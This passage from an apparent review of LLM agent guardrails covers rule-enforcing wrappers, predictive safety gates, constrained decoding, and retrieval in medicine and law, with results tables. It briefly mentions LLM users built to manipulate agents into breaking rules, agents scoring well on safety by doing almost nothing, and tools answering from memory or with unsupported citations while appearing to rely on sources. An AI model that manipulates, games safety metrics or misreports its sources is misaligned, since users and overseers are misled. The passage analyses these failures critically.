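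Hong and colleagues offer an explanation based on the agents' logs. When a guardrail blocks a call, it returns an error message identifying the rule the call would have broken. The agent can then find a permitted way to do the task, whereas without the guardrail it would have taken the wrong action and stopped. The error message gives the agent new information for its next attempt, which ordinary resampling does not. Some airline customers also ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable flight. In those tasks, following the rule is presumably part of the right answer.

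The hostile users in the table were language models instructed to manipulate the agent into breaking a particular rule. People can also defeat guardrails on purpose, so a guardrail that works well with ordinary users may still fail against an attacker.

### Rules that code could not enforce

The 33 requirements that resisted enforcement were of four kinds. Some concern style, such as a rule that a medical assistant should stay neutral. Others set a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. Engineers could enforce that order by splitting the agent into two and starting the second only when the first has finished, but they would have to redesign the system.

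A "no hallucination" rule forbids the airline agent from giving any information that did not come from the user or a tool. A guardrail enforcing this rule would have to determine what each sentence means and whether the tool results support it. Only a trained model can currently do that for free text, and such a model misses some violations.

The last kind requires common sense. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, which customers can do in many ways. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this perfectly, but a customer who writes "I think you owe me for the hotel" would get nothing. As with the kidney check and the out-of-date eGFR, the program enforces a rule that only resembles the intended one.

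Of the medical benchmark's 34 enforceable rules, the existing software enforced one and the researchers implemented 23. They left out the other ten because writing them takes medical knowledge the team lacked, such as which dosage units suit which drugs. A rule therefore counts as "enforceable" if a program could apply it once an expert had supplied the facts. The zeros in the medical rows cover fewer than half of the benchmark's 57 requirements, and the rules left out include some that protect patients from wrong doses.

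Some of the guardrails also rely on information that the agent supplies. Six of the airline agent's 16 tools needed an extra input before the wrapper could check them. To check who owns a ticket, for example, the wrapper compares the owner's ID with a customer ID that the agent enters. If the agent entered the owner's ID while serving a different customer, this check would pass, and only a separate identity check could catch the mistake.

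### Guardrails that predict consequences

Symbolic checks like these evaluate one call at a time, but some actions do harm only several steps later. A shield handles such cases with a model of the environment. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a less demanding approach, in which a language model predicts what each proposed action will lead to. They call the predictor a world model. In the main experiments, the same language model ran the agent and made the predictions.

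The experiment compared three settings. In the first, the agent worked without predictions. In the advice setting, it could consult the predictor but was free to ignore the result. In the gate setting, the wrapper sent proposed actions to the predictor and blocked any whose predicted risk was too high. The agent then had to propose a different action.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital office work with limits on which tools and data the agent may use. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, and its completion score gives partial credit. IS-Bench consists of chores in a simulated home. The table gives the share of chores the agent completed and the share it completed while passing every safety check.

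| Model | Setting | Office safety | Office completion | Chores completed | Chores completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| | Advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| | Gate | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No prediction | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| | Advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8% | 20.0% |
| | Gate | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6% | 33.0% |
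| GLM-5.3-Flash | No prediction | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
| | Advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| | Gate | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | No prediction | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| | Advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
| | Gate | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 26.0% |

In the office tasks, the gate raised the safety score for all four models by 3 to 10 points, but it lowered completion by 8 points for GLM and 5 for GPT-5.6-Terra. In the household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini, and GLM completed fewer chores safely with the gate than without it.

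Small differences in the household columns mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor during its chores, yet its rate of safely completed chores was 5.5 percentage points lower in the advice setting. The predictions cannot have caused this drop, so either the tool's presence changed the agent's behaviour or the results vary that much from run to run.

Advice also helped little in the office setting. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of tasks and then changed their next action about 90% of the time. But the researchers recorded a correction from an unsafe action to a safe one at most 20% of the time, and never for GPT-5.6-Terra.

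With the gate, the agent also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per office task as it did without prediction, and 3.2 times as many per chore. A symbolic check takes almost no computation.

With Qwen as the agent in the office tasks, the gate raised the safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen checked itself, but by 2.7 points with Gemini as the predictor and 3.7 with DeepSeek. If a model repeats its own mistakes when it checks itself, a different model should be a better predictor. These results do not refute that argument, because a predictor that simply blocks more actions also earns a higher safety score.

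### How good the predictions were

Zhao and colleagues also tested predictors on recordings of finished tasks, where they knew which actions had broken a safety rule. Seven models predicted whether the current action or a particular later one would break a rule, up to five actions ahead in office tasks and two in home tasks.

Models with high overall accuracy often missed many risky actions. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. For several models, the share of risky actions they caught fell sharply for actions after the current one, though not steadily for every model.

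Looking further ahead is harder because it also requires predicting what the agent will do in the meantime. A shield doesn't need this prediction because it checks every move that its abstraction allows. That is feasible for a water tank, but nobody has such an abstraction for general office work.

The researchers then altered the predictions in the office tasks to see whether their content mattered. A prediction contains a verdict, which the gate uses, and an explanation, which the agent reads if the gate blocks its action. In four versions of the test, they kept the verdict but deleted the explanation, garbled it, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler. In the fifth, they reversed both. They also ran a test without predictions, in which software carried out the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked what happened.

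| What the gate and agent received | Qwen safety | Qwen completion | GLM safety | GLM completion | Gemini safety | Gemini completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Result from a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a guardrail can improve safety even if the agent makes no real use of the predictions. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the gate still received the genuine verdict. It suggests that Qwen's safety score depended on the blocking, while the explanation helped the agent finish the task afterwards. That fits Hong and colleagues' account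 of why their error messages helped. Gemini, however, lost points on both scores when the explanation was missing, garbled or irrelevant.

The reversed predictions show that the safety score is flawed, because an agent can score well by doing very little. A reversed gate allows actions predicted to be dangerous and blocks those predicted to be safe. Since most actions are safe, the agent gets very little done and has few chances to break a rule. All three models earned a higher safety score with the reversed gate than with the working guardrail, and Gemini got a perfect 100 while completing almost nothing. The clinic wrapper that rejects every metformin order would also score equally well.

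Checking an action's actual result, instead of predicting it, raised Gemini's safety score by 10 points without reducing task completion. Poor predictions had probably limited that guardrail's performance. The change did not help Qwen or GLM. Even with a correct result for one action, the agent can still make mistakes later.

In one recorded chore, the gate failed even though the predictor had detected the danger. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt, and the predictor's feedback recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator reported that the strip could not be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the hazard had not changed, and the predictor's output mentioned the live strip but rated the risk at only 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the pour,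 and the agent failed the safety check. A symbolic rule against pouring water next to a live power strip would have blocked both attempts.

### Forcing outputs into a format

Other guardrails work while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *constrained decoding*, software removes each token that would break a grammar or a *schema*, which lists an output's required fields and the type of value each can hold. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The output always has the right form, so another program can read it.

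The scaling distorts the relative probabilities of valid outputs. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have a probability of 1/3. But the software checks only the next digit, and the first digit can be either 0 or 1. It is therefore 1 half the time, which forces the output 100, while 001 and 010 get a probability of 1/4 each. In a longer example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a string that should have a probability of 1/17 gets 1/2.

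*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calculates the distortion at each step from the *feasible mass* *α*, the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. The software divides each permitted token's probability by *α*, which produces a distortion of log(1/*α*). These distortions add up over the whole output. If the model would otherwise begin with "The answer is" but the schema requires a bracket, *α* is close to zero.

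In one example, a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and could output only a field containing the answer. It gave 27, the value of the intermediate step 2*x* − 1. When it could write a free-form draft before filling in the field, it gave the correct answer, 14.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, nevertheless prove that constraints do no harm under certain conditions. The correct answer must satisfy the constraint, and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without it. If *P* is the probability of the correct answer without the constraint, its probability with the constraint is

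*P* / (*α*<sub>1</sub> × *α*<sub>2</sub> × … × *α*<sub>T</sub>),

where the *α*s are the feasible masses along the way. None of them exceeds one, so the result is at least *P*.

The proof holds despite the distortion. If the correct answer in the three-digit example is 001, the constraint raises its probability from 1/8 to 1/4, although an undistorted method would raise it to 1/3.

The conditions can easily fail. If the format leaves no room for intermediate steps, the model's reasoning changes. A schema can also exclude the correct answer. Suppose a clinic's schema for repeat prescriptions requires the name of the current drug, a dose above zero and a frequency. If a patient on metformin has an eGFR of 24, the right response is to stop the drug and refer the patient to a doctor, but the schema cannot express this, so every output that fits it would be wrong.

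### What formats do to accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much requiring an output format lowers accuracy. Reddy and colleagues tested six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Describing the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 9 to 28 points.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Across six open models and four formats, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by only 1.6 more. The results probably differ because Reddy and colleagues' format, at least in their example, had a field for the answer but none for the working. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so how researchers set up the comparison matters.

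Both teams propose the same remedy, letting the model reason freely before imposing the format. The smallest model that Reddy and colleagues tested solved 39% of school arithmetic problems when it wrote a free draft first, up from 15%. Lee and colleagues also found that three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, though enforcing formats other than JSON, a common data format, greatly reduced the accuracy of one of them. A hospital that uses a current commercial model may therefore lose little accuracy by requiring well-formed outputs.

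Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained decoding with the same prompt and the same required format, and the constrained models did as well or better. Some of the improvement comes from strict scoring, which counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Other gains came from constraints that contained information about the answer. In one task, Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of four names. Enforcing the format alone left its accuracy at 53.6%. The engineers knew the answer had four letters, and adding that requirement to the constraint raised accuracy to 71.0%. In one case, a model had correctly worked out the letters a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". The constraint made it write "aady".

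A schema can enforce the format of an answer but cannot make the rest of it correct. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Enforcing the schema raised the share of outputs that fitted it from between 79% and 93% to 100%. This fixed mistakes such as text in a number field, but tasks that required several tool calls in the right order still went wrong.

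A schema can also hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three very small models on simple puzzles. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Similarly, a format check that catches malformed drug orders can still let a well-formed order for the wrong dose reach the pharmacy.

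Ray's calendar test illustrates the same point with an everyday task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn a meeting request into a calendar entry. With JSON requested only in the prompt, all 200 entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. When software enforced the schema, all were still valid but only 48% were correct. Nearly all the new errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. The schema required a whole number of at least 1, so it accepted 180.

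Removing forbidden tokens is unlikely to explain such a large drop by itself, because every entry the model wrote without enforcement was already valid. Something else probably differed between the two runs, such as the spacing or order of fields that the decoding software permits. Ray also found that one model's accuracy changed when different software enforced the same schema. Engineers should therefore measure the accuracy of the whole system after they add a schema, even if the schema seems to affect only presentation.

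### What the three designs isolate

Hong and colleagues kept the rules the same and varied only whether the wrapper enforced them. Their guardrails also had a perfect local model, because the simulation's database determined what was true. For example, any passenger recorded as having flown had flown. The experiment therefore shows what enforcement can do when records are accurate and complete, but not when, for instance, a patient's record is missing a scan from another hospital.

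Zhao and colleagues varied the guardrail's knowledge, whereas the decoding experiments mostly left out knowledge of the domain and varied the form of the output. Zhao and colleagues changed how much influence the predictions had, then replaced them with false ones or with observed results. Their gate can react to dangers for which nobody has written a check, but its verdicts are only as good as the language model that produces them. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a general trade-off between how much a guardrail covers and how strong its guarantees can be. The results fit that description, since schemas and symbolic rules never fail within their narrow scope, while the predictive gate covers much more and often fails.

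Measuring how far a guardrail can substitute for a better model requires varying both. Only the airline test comes close, because Hong and colleagues ran it with a weaker and a stronger model. The guardrails fully substituted for a better model in keeping the agent to the enforceable rules, since GPT-4o with guardrails had no violations and GPT-5 without them had violations in at least 20% of tasks. They were a poor substitute in completing tasks, raising GPT-4o's completion rate from 36% to 48%, while switching to GPT-5 without guardrails raised it to 68%. These figures are rough because the test had only 50 tasks, and GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o at many things besides understanding airline bookings. But a 20-point gap is hard to attribute to chance alone, and the guardrails could not close it because they identified forbidden actions but not the action the customer needed.

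## Expert evaluations of retrieval in medicine and law

Retrieval can help a model find the right answer because it gives the model knowledge, whereas the airline guardrails only reject its mistakes. Companies that sell AI to doctors and lawyers rely on retrieval heavily. But an answer with citations looks much the same whether or not the sources support it, so an expert usually has to read the sources to judge how well retrieval worked.

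### Where retrieval needs knowledge of the subject

Retrieval has three stages: finding passages, selecting among them and writing the answer. Engineers split a collection of documents into passages in advance, and a program converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the program converts it to a vector too and adds the few passages with the closest vectors to the language model's input. The model then has to pick out the relevant passages and write an answer from them.

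Every stage of retrieval takes some knowledge of the subject, as examples from commercial legal research tools show in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). In one, the question was whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, found documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. These documents matched the wording of the question, but the answer depends on the law of negligence, which a lawyer would have recognised before searching.

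The model has to determine which passages apply when it selects them. A ruling may come from the wrong state, or a later court may have overruled it, and the passage itself may not show either problem. The model then has to interpret the passage correctly when it writes the answer. For example, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced.

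### Eighteen experts and 80,502 judgements

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured each stage separately. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, both with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the retrieved passages, the citations and the 800 answers.

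The software searched PubMed, Wikipedia, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and a collection of articles for exam preparation, and returned 16 passages per question. The experts compared these with a list of essential statements, which a correct answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages supported even part of an essential statement, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 33% of the essential statements. Coverage was 40% for patients' questions but 26% for exam questions, whose long case histories contain many details for a search to match.

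The models also selected poorly from the passages the search returned. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. In the table, precision is the share of cited passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cited.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of selection | 41% | 43% |
| Recall of selection | 49% | 28% |
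| Answers free of factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Change with retrieval | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Change in the share of individual statements that were true | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in the share of answers with every essential statement | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Change in the share of essential statements included | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

Both models scored slightly worse with retrieval on every measure. However, a six-point difference is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true. The study is strong evidence that ordinary retrieval did not help these two models much, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

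In one error, a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her. In another, GPT-4o correctly treated a level of the hormone prolactin as normal when it answered from memory. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, because a passage written for a different context gave a lower limit. No search engine would count that passage as off topic, so the model would have had to account for the fact that normal ranges vary and that this one did not apply.

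### Searching with medical knowledge

Kim and colleagues then tried two improvements. In *query rewriting*, the model first answers the question from memory, and the software searches with that answer. In *filtering*, a second model removes irrelevant passages before the first model receives them. (The conformal method instead deletes doubtful claims after the model has written them.) The table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with 16 passages retrieved.

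| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With rewriting and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

With the best number of passages for each set, the gains over no retrieval reached 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA. Ordinary retrieval with 32 passages had already raised MedMCQA by 9.2 points, so not all of that gain came from the improvements. GPT-4o gained at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It had no significant gain on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval.

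Both improvements add medical knowledge to the search. Rewriting uses the model's existing knowledge of the likely answer, and raised the share of passages that the filter marked as relevant from 13% to 32%. The experts labelled the 3,200 passages used to train the filter. GPT-4o, used as a filter without that training, identified 32% of the relevant passages, while the trained filter, built on the much smaller Llama model, identified 66%.

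### Why other studies find larger benefits

Several studies are more favourable to retrieval. *RAG-X* (2026), a paper on diagnosing retrieval errors, cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.35. That would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time to about 76%. In *PetQA* (2026), a test of veterinary questions, retrieval made written answers more factual for 12 of 18 models but less helpful for 10.

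*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) reports the most consistent gains. Seven models were given the title of a published meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies, and asked for its conclusion. Other language models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5, and these scores agreed well with those given by people with biomedical training. All seven models scored higher when they were given the abstracts of the earlier studies than when they answered from memory. Gemini Flash 2.5 rose from 2.90 to 3.16, and Gemma 27B from 1.77 to 2.58.

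Specialists also rated one retrieval system highly. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara et al., 2026), ten specialists scored summaries without knowing who or what had written them. Summaries that Anthropic's Sonnet wrote using retrieval software scored 9.12 out of 10 for correctness, compared with 9.14 for the specialists' own and 8.16 for GPT-4o's using the same software. The specialists still preferred the human summaries most often, citing drug doses, well-chosen references and clinical judgement. The study used only ten questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference between Sonnet and the experts. A headache specialist also helped write the software's instructions, including which types of study to trust most.

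The results conflict partly because the studies used different document collections. Ha and colleagues made sure theirs contained the right abstracts, whereas the passages in Kim's study often lacked the answer. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. The clearest exception came when the software searched PubMed to answer questions that experts had based on PubMed articles. Elsewhere, posts from the public forum Yahoo Answers were about as useful as medical textbooks, which suggests that the models gained little from either.

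The benefit of retrieval also depends on the type of question. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on dermatology. Retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.0% on exam questions, and from 77.1% to 80.5% on case reports published after the models' training. The weakest model, Gemma 3, gained 8.6 points on the exam questions and 22.7 on the new cases. Larger gains on new cases are what we would expect if retrieval mainly supplies facts that a model has not learned, but recency may not explain the whole difference, because only the exam questions were multiple-choice.

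For these figures, Chanda and colleagues counted only the questions for which the retrieval software classified the evidence it found as sufficient, about 45% of the total. Their results therefore reflect retrieval when the search succeeds, while Kim's also include failed searches.

The third factor is the strength of the model. A weak model can gain more from the passages but is worse at using them. In Nourbakhsh's tests, retrieval lowered Mistral-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection. The scores of the two 70-billion-parameter models mostly changed less.

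### How much of the gap retrieval closes

Three of these studies tested both weak and strong models, so they allow a direct comparison between adding retrieval and using a better model.

| Test | Weaker model alone | Weaker model with retrieval | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology exam questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Gemma 3: 76.9% | 85.5% | GPT-5: 92.7% |
| New dermatology cases (Chanda and colleagues) | Gemma 3: 37.5% | 60.2% | GPT-5: 77.1% |
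| MedQA, with rewriting and filtering (Kim and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B: 67.2% | 76.2% | GPT-4o: 92.2% |
| Conclusions of meta-analyses, with the correct abstracts (Ha and colleagues) | Gemma 27B: 1.77 | 2.58 | Gemini Flash 2.5: 2.90 |

Retrieval closed about a third to three quarters of the gap between the weaker and stronger models. In every row, the stronger model did better from memory than the weaker one did with documents, even though most of these tests favoured retrieval by supplying the correct abstracts or leaving out failed searches.

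Retrieval can completely close a smaller gap between models. With the correct abstracts, Qwen3 8B scored 2.72 on the meta-analyses, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini without any (2.70). Retrieval can also partly replace specialist training. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained further on medicine, outscored ordinary Gemma by 0.40 points without abstracts, but by only 0.14 when both had the correct ones.

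### Legal research tools

Lawyers need citations as well as answers, and legal database companies promised that retrieval would make both reliable. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested this and similar claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly before running the tests. Legal experts marked an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool gave no real answer or no citation for its main points.

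| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI achieved this mainly by not answering. Nearly half of the answers it did give were false or wrongly sourced, a rate not significantly better than GPT-4's.

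The causes of hallucination match the stages of retrieval. A poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found the right documents. Sources that did not legally apply contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool. In one such answer, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. A validator that checks only whether a cited case exists would pass that answer.

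Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports Thomson Reuters's complaint that the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which the company had not designed for searching case law. The researchers replied that the company had repeatedly refused them access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company answered that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, had found an accuracy of about 90%.

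LexisNexis told the same outlet that its own data indicated a much lower hallucination rate. It explained that "linked" meant users could click through to the source, which is a much weaker promise than a correct answer. It also advertised the study as a win over its rival in *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*.

Figures of 42% and 90% for the same product need not contradict each other. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, including many about conflicting or overturned rulings, and did not claim they were typical. Thomson Reuters measured accuracy on the questions its customers tend to ask. The company did not publish its data, so outsiders cannot check how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the grading.

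Newer tools do better on a different test. In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions from US law firms. *VLAIR* reports that the specialist products averaged 80% for accuracy on the questions they answered, as did ChatGPT with web search. On a combined score that also counted sources and presentation, the four products scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources because of their databases.

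These results do not cover current Westlaw or Lexis tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that key companies did not take part and that at least one major vendor did but then withheld its results. Vals AI also told each product which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the hardest parts of the task. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

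### Citations that look right

An error with a real citation is harder to notice than an invented case. In April 2026 a US appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief that his staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw assistant. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the cases in the brief existed but some quotations were false. One brief can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that retrieving from a trusted database doesn't guarantee that quoted text matches the source.

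Chanda and colleagues measured how citations affect doctors' answers. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

When physicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one, a citation usually seemed to support the wrong answer. In 25 cases, the physician was right, the AI was wrong and none of its sources seemed to support it; physicians kept their answer in 23 of these. In another 23 cases, a source did seem to support the AI's wrong answer, and physicians kept theirs in only eight. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. Still, many designs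 rely on a human reader to catch retrieval errors, and these physicians were least reliable when the source was on topic but did not prove the answer.

### When the passages are missing the answer or contradict it

Retrieval seems to interfere with a model's ability to fall back on what it has learned when the passages are insufficient. Kim and colleagues looked at the essential statements that no retrieved passage supported. Llama included 51.3% of these statements in its answers without retrieval, but only 44.8% when given 16 passages. GPT-4o's figure fell less, from 64.2% to 62.1%.

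Irrelevant text can also undo the benefit of a successful search. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 100 yes, no or maybe research questions for which the software had found enough evidence. Llama-3.1-70B answered 41% correctly from memory and 66% with evidence from a keyword search. When the researchers added 20 unrelated documents to the evidence, its score fell to 26%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Qwen2.5-72B scored 38% from memory and 35% with the evidence alone. Stronger models may cope better. In the *MedMeta* tests, Gemini Flash 2.5 and o4-mini did about as well when software had to find the right abstracts among 22,750 irrelevant ones as when they received only the right ones.

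Conflicts between a retrieved document and the model's memory are harder to handle, because either may be wrong. Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All seven models wrote conclusions based on the false claims, and their scores fell to about 1 out of 5, lower than when they had only the title. The test is extreme, since no real library contains only reversed findings, and a person asked to summarise those abstracts might also have repeated the false claims. But a retracted trial or an outdated drug label could mislead a model in the same way on a smaller scale.

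A tool can also retrieve accurate text and then contradict it. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned the standard under which courts judged abortion laws by whether they placed an "undue burden" on women. Ask Practical Law AI described the standard as current law when asked when it applies. All three articles it cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned it in the title. Magesh and colleagues could not inspect the tool, but they suggest that models may follow a rule that appears very often in their training data instead of the retrieved text.

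Instructing the model to always trust the documents would have corrected the abortion answer, but it would not have helped with the reversed abstracts or the prolactin error. Always trusting memory would defeat the purpose of retrieval. When the documents and its memory disagree, the model has to work out why in order to choose well. The law may have changed, the study may be unsound, or the passage may concern a different kind of patient.

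### Guessing and abstaining

A model should report that it can't answer when neither the retrieved passages nor its memory contains the answer. In Vals AI's test of legal research tools, Alexi reported that it could not find the right documents for two questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT each did so for eight. All three scored about 80% for accuracy on the questions they answered, so they must have given flawed answers much more often than they reported failing to find the documents.

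Two equally knowledgeable models can differ a lot in how many wrong answers they give. Suppose each knows the answer to 70% of a clinic's questions. If one answers 60% of the remaining questions wrongly, the other answers 5% of them wrongly, and both otherwise abstain, they will give wrong answers to 18% and 1.5% of all questions, respectively. For an organisation that cannot check every answer, that difference could matter more than several percentage points of accuracy.

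Scoring rules can reward guessing. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answered from memory anyway, and often received partial credit. These answers may be useful to a lawyer who will check them, but parts of them are not based on any source, even though retrieval was used to base answers on sources.

### What retrieval supplies and what it presupposes

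Retrieval works well for documented facts that change, such as a new ruling, a recent case report or the current kidney-function threshold for metformin. Training cannot keep a model up to date with these, and even GPT-5 improved when given case reports. Citations also let readers check the facts, though this helps only if they do.

To use retrieved facts, a system must already be able to identify what the question is about, which sources apply to this patient or court, and when an exception overrides the general rule. These abilities are part of a domain model. Documents may also describe how to make these judgments, but the system would need the same abilities to find and apply those documents. Retrieval also provides no information about a particular case beyond the records it searches, so it would not have revealed that the metformin patient's eGFR was out of date.

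Engineers can store some of this knowledge as data. Westlaw, for example, puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. But Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the software wrote the text first and then withheld citations to flagged cases. If so, the flag was accurate and the filter worked as designed, but it left the false statement in place and made it harder for a lawyer to check by removing the citation.

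## What deployed systems and accidents show

The experts who tested retrieval tools chose the questions, but a deployed system also encounters conditions that nobody chose, such as a citywide power cut or a sensor miscalibrated by a repair shop. Investigators can often reconstruct what each component did, sometimes to a tenth of a second. Their reports are good evidence of how guards fail in practice, but they don't reliably show how often guards fail.

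Accident reports alone cannot give a failure rate, which requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which the system could have failed. Investigators write reports about serious failures, and seldom about accidents that a guard prevented. Even if investigators attribute most of the guard failures they report to a bad sensor reading, most guard failures need not start that way, because bad readings may be easier to trace than other causes. But one well-documented case is enough to establish a mechanism. If people have died because a system applied a correct safety rule to a false measurement, then a correct rule is not sufficient for safety.

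### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) convert this requirement into a failure rate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. All aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the critical failure rate can be no higher than about one per billion flight hours.

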